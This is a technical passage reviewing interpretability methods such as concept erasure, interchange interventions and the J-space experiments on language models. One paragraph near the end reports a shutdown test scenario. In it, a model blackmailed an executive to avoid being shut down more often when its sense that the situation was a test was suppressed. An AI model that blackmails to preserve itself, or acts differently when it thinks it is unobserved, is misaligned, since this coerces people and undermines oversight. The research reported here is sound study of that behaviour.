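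In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from BERT's last layer, measured how well BERT then predicted each word, and treated a drop in accuracy as evidence that BERT had used the property. Because almost any damage to an activation can lower accuracy, they added two controls. The first removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. The second gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step, to check whether losing that property alone could explain the drop.

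BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. It is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | BERT accuracy, random directions | BERT accuracy, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
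| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline, but removing the boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on the task was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the comparison is rough because INLP deleted very different numbers of directions for different properties.

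The evidence is strongest for coarse part of speech. Random deletion did little harm, and giving the labels back fully restored BERT's accuracy. The errors were also consistent with missing part-of-speech information. In a second experiment, which hid the word to be predicted, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" in place of "and".

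The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weak, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the important properties. INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so deleting dimensions at random was almost as destructive. In the experiment with hidden words, both kinds of deletion left an accuracy of 4.67%.

### Perfect linear erasure

INLP stops when its latest probe fails, which doesn't guarantee that every linear probe would fail. *LEACE* (2023), whose title stands for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact condition. Let z be a categorical property, written as a list with a 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The following statements are equivalent:

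- No linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The mean activation is the same for every category.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every entry of z.

Under a convex loss, a linear probe cannot beat a constant guess if all categories have the same mean activation. The probe's average prediction for a category equals its prediction at that category's mean, so equal means give every category the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, always guessing that average does at least as well as the probe's varying predictions. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy, the loss has zero slope with respect to the probe's weights, which forces the means to be equal.

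The guarantee covers losses such as cross-entropy and squared error, but not accuracy. Suppose a data set has equally many nouns and verbs, and one coordinate is 1 for three quarters of the nouns and −3 for the rest, and −1 for three quarters of the verbs and 3 for the rest. Nouns and verbs both have a mean of 0, yet guessing "noun" whenever the coordinate is positive is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which is 0.56 in this example, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

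Many linear edits make the covariance zero. The one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that then correlate with z, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. When z is a single number or a yes/no label, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − h̄) / (w·k)] k,

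where k lists the covariance of each coordinate with z, and w = Σ⁻¹k contains the least-squares weights of a probe for z. The eraser thus measures the property with w but removes it along k, the direction in which the activations vary with z. INLP uses the probe's weights for both steps, and those weights also depend on how the coordinates vary together, as the two-channel example from brain imaging showed.

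A two-dimensional example from *LEACE* makes the difference concrete. Let s and z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let h = (s, s + z). Here k = (0, 1) and w = (−1, 1), so w·h = z and the formula gives

r(h) = (s, s + z) − z(0, 1) = (s, s).

The edit removes z and preserves s, with a mean squared change of 1. Deleting the second coordinate would also remove z, but with a mean squared change of 2. A round of INLP deletes the direction (−1, 1) and leaves (s + z/2, s + z/2), from which a linear probe can still partly predict z. The next round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes both z and s.

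*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with its new eraser, which removed 17 dimensions per layer. INLP removed 360, and probes could still predict part of speech better than guessing the most common label would. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with the new method, which did little before layer 8. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when BERT could see the words, once they subtracted the effect of their random control. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect general damage from INLP more than the role of part of speech.

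### When erasing an unused property changes the output

Suppose that a and b in the toy network, where h = (10a, b) and y = b, have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear eraser for a then returns

r(h) = (0, b − 0.9a).

The output changes from b to b − 0.9a and keeps only 19% of its variance, although g gives no weight to a. A better eraser would also have to change b, because perfect linear erasure requires every coordinate to be uncorrelated with a, and b is correlated with it. SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label while preventing linear probes from recovering the erased concept. This protects some of the useful signal, but SPLINCE also has to change b.

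When a property is correlated with other features, removing it with INLP can damage those features more than the correlation requires. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to correlated features even when the property's own features classify every example perfectly. This happens when a correlated feature helps separate the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, because using it widens the gap between the classes. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the correlated feature as well.

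They tested this on classifiers that should not use the property. For example, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences, only on data in which the presence of negation words such as "never" did not vary. They then used INLP to erase negation, in data where it correlated with contradiction to varying degrees. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance except where there was no correlation. In two tasks based on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers used the erased property.

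Stopping INLP earlier does not fix this. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was meant to erase sentence length. When the two labels agreed on 80% of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after a few rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure, because INLP had mixed the two features and made the classifier depend on length.

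Deleting random directions is a weak control for this kind of damage, because a random direction rarely lines up with the correlated feature. It is more useful to collect data in which the property varies independently of other features. If a and b are uncorrelated in the toy network, erasing a returns (0, b), and the output stays the same. Researchers can't always find such data, since many linguistic properties are strongly correlated with word identity and position.

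Erasure can also harm the output by producing activations that the network never encounters in normal use. If a layer encodes grammatical number as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, erasing it gives 0 on every input. The later layers were not trained to handle 0, so the output may get worse more because the value is unfamiliar than because the information is missing.

Confusion of this kind probably contributed to the largest effects in *LEACE*. Its concept scrubbing procedure erases information about part of speech at the input to every layer in turn. This raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made part of speech seem far more important. In Pythia 6.9B, even the newer method raised the loss to 3.57, worse than the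 2.66 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part of speech could still have used token frequencies, so the erasure must have disrupted other computations too.

### When erasing a used property changes nothing

A linear eraser leaves nonlinear information in place. In the layer (p, q, pq) from the discussion of usable information, pq is uncorrelated with p and with q, so linearly erasing the product gives (p, q, 0). A later layer can still recover the product by multiplying p by q.

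Something like this recovery occurs in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than usual. After erasure in the second half of the network, the drop was 16.6 to 46.4 points. Concept scrubbing prevents this recovery by erasing the property again at every layer, but it causes more disruption. Nonlinear erasers fitted to one class of nonlinear probes have not worked well against others. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear probes without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

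Completely deleting one copy of some information can leave a network's output unchanged even if the network uses that information, because a second copy may be enough to produce the same output. For example, if a gate is on when A or B is on, and both are on, turning off only one of them leaves the gate on, but turning off both turns it off.

Exchanging one copy still changes the output of that gate on some inputs. With three copies and a reader that takes the majority, exchanging one copy never changes the output, so the researcher has to edit copies together. The number of possible groups grows exponentially, to more than a million for 20 attention heads.

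A linear eraser applied to a complete cut avoids part of this problem because it removes every linear copy in the layer. Redundancy is a bigger problem when a test targets only one attention head, direction or token position. A signal can be spread across layers. In Darade and Thorat's arithmetic networks, exchanging the digit position along its route to the output gave the other problem's answer almost every time when done at all layers, but in only 67.6% of cases when done at just the most sensitive layer.

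### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies in a value from another input, so it leads to a more specific prediction than deletion does. The output should change in a particular way and not just get worse. The procedure tests a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task with an intermediate variable, such as the number of the subject in a sentence.
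2. Choose the part of an activation that might encode this variable.
3. Run the network on a source input and store that part.
4. Run the network on a base input, but overwrite the same part with the stored values.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm would return if the variable had its source value and everything else came from the base input.

If the base sentence begins "The key to the cabinets" and the source sentence has a plural subject, the network should now continue with "are". Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

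A perfect score is trivial if the hypothesis is too simple. Exchanging a complete cut always produces the source input's output, which matches a hypothesized algorithm that just returns the source's answer. The input pairs therefore have to include cases in which the correct result depends on both inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) add in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a perfect score supports the hypothesis only for the interventions the researcher performed.

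The variable may not correspond to individual neurons, so researchers often exchange a direction or a larger subspace. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

In a more general form, an invertible map A changes the coordinates before the exchange:

h′ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A(h_base) + D·A(h_source)],

where D is a matrix that selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a linear A. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts A to increase the probability of the output that the algorithm predicts after each exchange. Since it trains on the outcome of the test, researchers have to measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

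When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small can continue with "Mary". Earlier work suggested that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Wu and colleagues used DAS to learn a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8. When they exchanged the information along it, the model switched to the name expected under this account in about 70% of cases. Exchanges before layer 8 succeeded in only about 11%, so most of the signal arises in that layer. Exchanging the output of any single attention head there never succeeded, which suggests that many heads carry the signal together.

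### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can control the output even though the network doesn't use it in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes one number x, computes a hidden layer with three coordinates, and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first coordinate varies with the input, but the reader gives it a weight of 0. The second has a weight of 2 but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

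Suppose we exchange the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying from a run with input x′ into a run with input x. The two runs differ along v by (x′ − x)/√2, and this difference comes entirely from the first coordinate. Adding it back along v splits it equally between the first and second coordinates:

h′ = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).

The output becomes 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden layer is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The interchange accuracy is perfect even though v doesn't include the third coordinate, which carries x in ordinary runs. The exchange moved variation from the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which does affect it but normally doesn't vary.

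Makelov and colleagues detect this in a real network by splitting a direction into a part that affects the next weight matrix's output and a part that doesn't. If the network uses the direction, exchanging only the first part should have about the same effect as exchanging the whole direction. In each MLP of GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so a space of at least 2,304 dimensions in the hidden layer has no effect on the MLP's output.

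They applied the test to the name task, using a direction that DAS had learned in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the correct name each exchange removed on average. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed.

| Exchanged at the last token | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
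| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part read by three key heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot reach later layers. Exchanging the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference instead. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction passed the test.

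Makelov and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why editing a fact in a language model can work even at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. For example, a small change to one MLP's weights can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction of the MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the next matrix's output, the intervention stopped working.

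#### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test for it is faulty. In the three-coordinate network, the third coordinate, v = (0, 0, 1), is the obviously genuine direction. The reader's weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of v that it reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along this shorter vector with x = 1 and x′ = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

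This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale the part that is read so that it has length 1 before the exchange. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but working through the example shows that it makes the illusion smaller.

| Direction | Output, whole direction | Output, part that is read | Output, same part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
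| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, so the test can't separate them in this network, whose single output depends on only one direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The MLP also writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions there.

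Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find any structure, and they point out that the other measure can change a lot while the model's behaviour stays the same. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference for that name but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three with effects of this size would be enough to switch the answer.

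The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Both found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost no interchange accuracy in the MLP. They disagree about whether finding a direction that works only when a researcher intervenes is a discovery about the network or a mistake about its normal computation. The most informative comparison for learning what the output depends on in ordinary runs is between exchanging the direction and exchanging the whole component, which preserves the natural relations between its coordinates. If exchanging the whole MLP has almost no effect but exchanging one of its directions has a large one, the large effect is not evidence that the MLP normally supplies the information. Another possibility is that the MLP contains two signals that cancel in ordinary runs, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that most MLPs would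 have such pairs.

### Exchanges that create unnatural activations

The three-coordinate network never produces the hidden layer (3, 2, 1) by itself, because its second coordinate is always zero. Exchanging part of an activation between two inputs can thus create an activation that the network would not produce naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, and two of them are at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs, some exchanges will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the exchanged coordinates.

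Grant and colleagues measured how far edited activations were from natural ones for three methods: adding the difference between two class means, splicing in SAE reconstructions, and exchanging subspaces learned by a version of DAS. With all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

An unnatural activation doesn't necessarily invalidate an experiment. If the unnatural part lies in directions that later layers don't use, it doesn't affect the output. An unusually large value is also harmless if the output depends only on whether the component is positive or negative. But an unnatural activation may switch on a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The output can then match the hypothesis for the wrong reason, or behaviour can change on inputs that the experiment didn't cover. Whether a deviation matters also depends on the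 claim being tested, because a change that leaves the output intact may still alter an intermediate layer and so undermine a claim about that layer.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. When Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the edited activations deviated less and interchange accuracy stayed the same. In artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also made the learned subspaces work better on unfamiliar inputs. High interchange accuracy is more convincing when it remains under such a penalty, although near-natural activations don't guarantee that the network uses its usual pathway.

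### Why interventions need an assumption about form

DAS normally searches only for linear subspaces, but the definition of an interchange intervention allows any invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden activations and that the hidden layer can lead to every possible output. The paper's definition of a match also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

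A small example shows how a powerful map can create the match. Let p and q each be +1 or −1, let the hidden layer be h = (p, q), and let the network return q. Now consider an algorithm that first computes u = pq and then returns up. Since p² = 1, its output is also q. The network never multiplies anything, but we can choose the nonlinear map

A(p, q) = (pq, p),

which is invertible on these four activations. To exchange u, we keep p from the base input and take u′ = p′q′ from the source. Undoing the map gives the hidden layer (p, u′p), and the network returns u′p, which is exactly what the algorithm predicts. The interchange accuracy is 100% even though the network never computes u. The map does the multiplication itself and then selects an activation that leads to the required output.

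No linear map can do this. After a linear exchange, the output would be a weighted sum of p, q, p′ and q′, and no such sum equals the product p·p′·q′ on every pair of inputs.

Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. With nonlinear maps, they reached interchange accuracies above 80% on an equality task in networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, their maps reached 100% in randomly initialised language models. They could also match the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve the task. The dispute over probe capacity also applies to these maps, because a sufficiently powerful map can learn the task just as a large probe can.

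Restricting the search to linear maps blocks such constructions, but it could miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that some networks encode some information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A simpler map is still more informative than a complex one with the same score, and they found that the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as the language models were trained. Researchers can also fit the same class of maps to an untrained copy of the network. If that copy also reaches 100%, the score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

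## A small share of variance with a large effect: the J-space experiments

Exchanges can also directly test whether the part of the activations with more variance has more effect on the output. A researcher splits activations into a part with little of the variance and a remainder with most of it, exchanges each separately, and compares the effects. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a large set of such experiments, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) chose the small part by its average effect on the words a model produces.

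### The Jacobian lens

If we slightly change the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, the final residual stream changes at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t converts the change at t into the change at t′. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

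The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts this one matrix in the place of all the later layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓh)).

The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its final residual stream into a score for each token, and norm is the rescaling it applies first. The lens produces a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

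Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token. Apart from details of the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the activation, divided by a scale shared by all tokens (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). Moving the activation along a J-lens vector therefore makes its token more likely on average, either immediately or later in the text.

Opposite effects cancel in the average, but not in the squared sensitivity that determines how much an error changes the output. Suppose a step along some direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is 0, although the direction affects the output every time. So the lens favours directions that affect particular words consistently. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives a related preference for "coherent features",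 which behave like the directions in a dynamical system along which small disturbances grow most.

### The J-space and the remainder

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can together span the whole stream. With enough of them, one could rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many may be combined. The J-space is the set of all sums

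a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0,

where v₁, …, vₖ are any k of the J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which the researchers approximate with a greedy search. The remainder is the activation minus its J-space part. This is a sparse bottleneck like that of an SAE, but its dictionary comes from the lens and not from training on reconstruction error.

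The limit is 25 because, in the median case, adding another J-lens vector after about 25 improved the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction did. With that many vectors, the J-space part explained at most 10% of the variance in each of the five layers tested. This figure excludes the variance that an equally large set of random directions explains, so the raw share is somewhat higher. The reconstruction is still very poor by the standards of SAEs, which often explain well over half of the variance.

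### Exchanging each part of a concept

In one experiment, the model has to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the chosen item's J-lens vector with that of another item. If V is the matrix whose two columns are these vectors, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the activation's coordinates along them are c = V⁺h, and the new activation is

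h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two coordinates. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After a swap of "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby" instead of "Soccer".

A direction outside the J-space might control the answer equally well. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length). Swapping the J-space part still brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

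But the researchers rescaled every change in this experiment to the same length. If the J-space part holds 6.5% of the squared length, it is about √0.065, or 0.25, times as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is about 0.97 times as long. Rescaling therefore enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The figures of 59% and 5% compare the effects of changes of equal length, not how much each part contributes at its natural size. For small changes, the effect on the output grows with the square of the length, so the J-space part contributes more at natural size only if the output is more than about 14 times (0.935/0.065) as sensitive to it as to the remainder.

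A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, added either the J-space part of a concept vector or the remainder while it read the user's message, and asked what it detected. At the most effective strength, the model reported the concept nearly as often with the J-space part as with the pure J-lens vector. The remainder produced few reports even at strengths several times larger, so its greater natural length would not have been enough to match the J-space part.

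### Two-step questions

A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first work out "spider" and then retrieve the number of legs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors of "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions, Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 each ranked the answer expected after the swap first on 70%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so on 54%.

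The researchers again built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, this time from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They call this vector a probe, although it is a difference of averages rather than a trained predictor. Its J-space part, with 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance. The table shows the results on 90 questions beside those of the naming experiment.

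| What the researchers exchanged | New item in the top five (naming) | New answer ranked first (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Gurnee and colleagues describe no rescaling for the two-step questions, and the swap formula gives the same h′ if we double the length of both vectors, because the coordinates halve. The size of the change therefore depends on how strongly the activation itself points along the exchanged directions. This makes 61% against 28% a better guide to natural contributions than 59% against 5%, and the gap there is much smaller. Still, the part with some 85–90% of the variance had less than half the effect of the other part.

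### What the clamp rules out

The 28% could arise in two ways. The remainder might influence the answer without going through the J-space. Or later layers might compute the new concept from the altered remainder and write it into the J-space, where still later layers read it.

To test whether the remainder acted through the J-space or independently of it, Gurnee and colleagues first ran the model normally and recorded the original concept's J-space coordinates, both for the tokens that made up the J-space part of its vector and for the token that names it. In a second run, they swapped the remainder while resetting those coordinates to their recorded values at every position and layer. An independent route would still work under this clamp, but the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

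The remainder may still matter. If later layers compute J-space content from it in ordinary runs, it is an earlier step on the same path. The clamp also keeps the original concept in place, which favours the original answer. Suppose a network gives one answer when 3j + r is positive and another when it is negative, where j is the J-space part, r is the remainder, and both start at 1. Changing r to −1 while j stays at 1 lowers the sum from 4 to 2 but leaves the answer unchanged. The test could miss a weak direct effect of the remainder in the same way, because it counts only answers that reach first place.

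### The same information in different tasks

Whether the output depends on J-space content also varies with the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked four kinds of question about each. The name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates for all four. They then swapped it for another language at the question's tokens, for example replacing Spanish with French.

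| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit report: name the language | Spanish | French |
| Flexible inference: name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continuation: continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Anomaly detection: does the passage switch languages partway through? | Yes | Yes |

Across the passages, explicit report and flexible inference followed the swap in essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection hardly changed. So a claim that the model "uses" the language name is incomplete unless it specifies the task. The readout was similar in all of these tasks, so it could not have shown on its own which ones depended on the name.

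The two negative results apply only to the question's tokens. The experiment shows that continuation did not depend on the language name at those tokens, but it doesn't exclude a role for J-space content elsewhere, because attention can still fetch information about the language from the passage itself.

In another experiment, the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. It broke its lines at about the right place, yet number words were essentially absent from the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed F to S. The swap didn't move the line breaks, as one would expect if the J-space held no character count while the model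 was continuing the text.

A network can also use the same representation differently in different layers. The model was given a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and told to name either the country it described or a different one. Deleting the J-lens vector for "France" in the early part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. An equally large change to another country's vector had a much smaller effect. Deleting the "France" vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. On these 63 items, the model needed the early vector to avoid the word but not to say it.

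### Deleting the J-space

The swaps target one concept at a time. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and removed the activation's component along them. They did this over a light, medium or heavy range of layers. They left in place the vectors for the ten tokens the model ranked most likely to come next in a normal run, so that the deletion would not simply block the answer.

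Heavy deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It barely affected sentiment classification, grammar judgements, finding answers within a text, or multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and TriviaQA's factual questions fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing deleted. On ordinary text, the deletion disturbed most next-token predictions much less than it did two-step answers.

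The researchers also deleted random directions for comparison. As in amnesic probing, this is a weak control unless the deletions are matched in size, because ten random directions usually account for far less of an activation than ten chosen for being strongly active. The difference in results between tasks is better evidence that the damage was selective. It could still reflect how easily each task is disrupted, because most of the tasks where performance held up require the model to choose or copy an answer, and most of those where it fell require the model to produce one. For example, MMLU and TriviaQA both require factual recall, but of the two, performance fell only on TriviaQA.

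A comparison within one set of problems avoids some of this difficulty. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, deletion did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

### How much follows from the choice of directions

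The J-space experiments select directions for their effect on the output and then find that those directions affect the output. The toy network shows how far this can go. Keep the hidden layer h = (10a, b), but let the reader return

y = h₁/10 + h₂ = a + b.

The lens vector is the gradient of y, which is v = (0.1, 1) on every input. The analogue of a concept vector is the hidden layer's covariance with y, k = (10, 1), because the hidden layer changes on average in proportion to k when y rises. The component of k along v is about (0.2, 1.98), which holds 3.9% of k's squared length. The remainder, about (9.8, −0.98), is perpendicular to v and has no effect on y, however large it is. In a linear network, choosing v by its effect therefore guarantees that the component along v has all of the effect, even when it holds a small share of the variance.

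Here v also equals the least-squares weights for predicting y from h. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the J-lens to the best linear readout more generally, and works out how the two differ when the network is nonlinear or the activations are not normally distributed.

Part of this argument also applies to language models, although they are not linear. When the J-space part is the best fit, the remainder is perpendicular to the J-lens vectors used in the fit. If one of those vectors is for the concept's name, the remainder has no average first-order effect on that word's score, apart from any effect of normalisation. The 5% success rate in the naming experiment is therefore close to what we would expect from the way the remainder is constructed. Gurnee and colleagues also expected some link between lens readouts and the words a model says.

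The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the intervention changes one word and the test measures its effect on another. Swapping "spider" and "ant" has to produce "6", and choosing a lens vector for its effect on "ant" does not guarantee that. It might still happen if the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' vectors directly. If the intermediate swap had worked through such an overlap, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier.

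The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, considers a related explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The model might represent a general "Frenchness" and add a direction for "capital city" to get Paris, without working out France as a separate step. If so, swapping France should work about as well as swapping Paris. Nanda thinks the difference in depth counts against this, although on some prompts in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps did work about equally well.

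Nanda finds the arithmetic results particularly convincing. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues then changed each number by adding a difference between average activations, a method that doesn't use lens vectors. These changes altered the answer when made at the same depths where the lens had shown the numbers.

Interventions on longer written answers are harder to interpret. In one test scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. When the researchers deleted J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda points out that the deletion may have worked by preventing the model from writing such words, since what a model has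 written affects how it continues. He still expects some real effect.

### What the remainder does

The line-width experiment shows that a model can use information outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks of this kind as automatic, and argue that the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context requires. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

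In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied a case that does not look automatic, in which a model either accepts or rejects an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (correctly 127). On logical constraint problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. In Llama, the J-space part of the activations held none of the state that controlled whether the model adopted the answer, and they reproduced this separation in Qwen. The J-space was related to the model's stated verdict, but the decision to adopt the answer depended on the rest of the activations.

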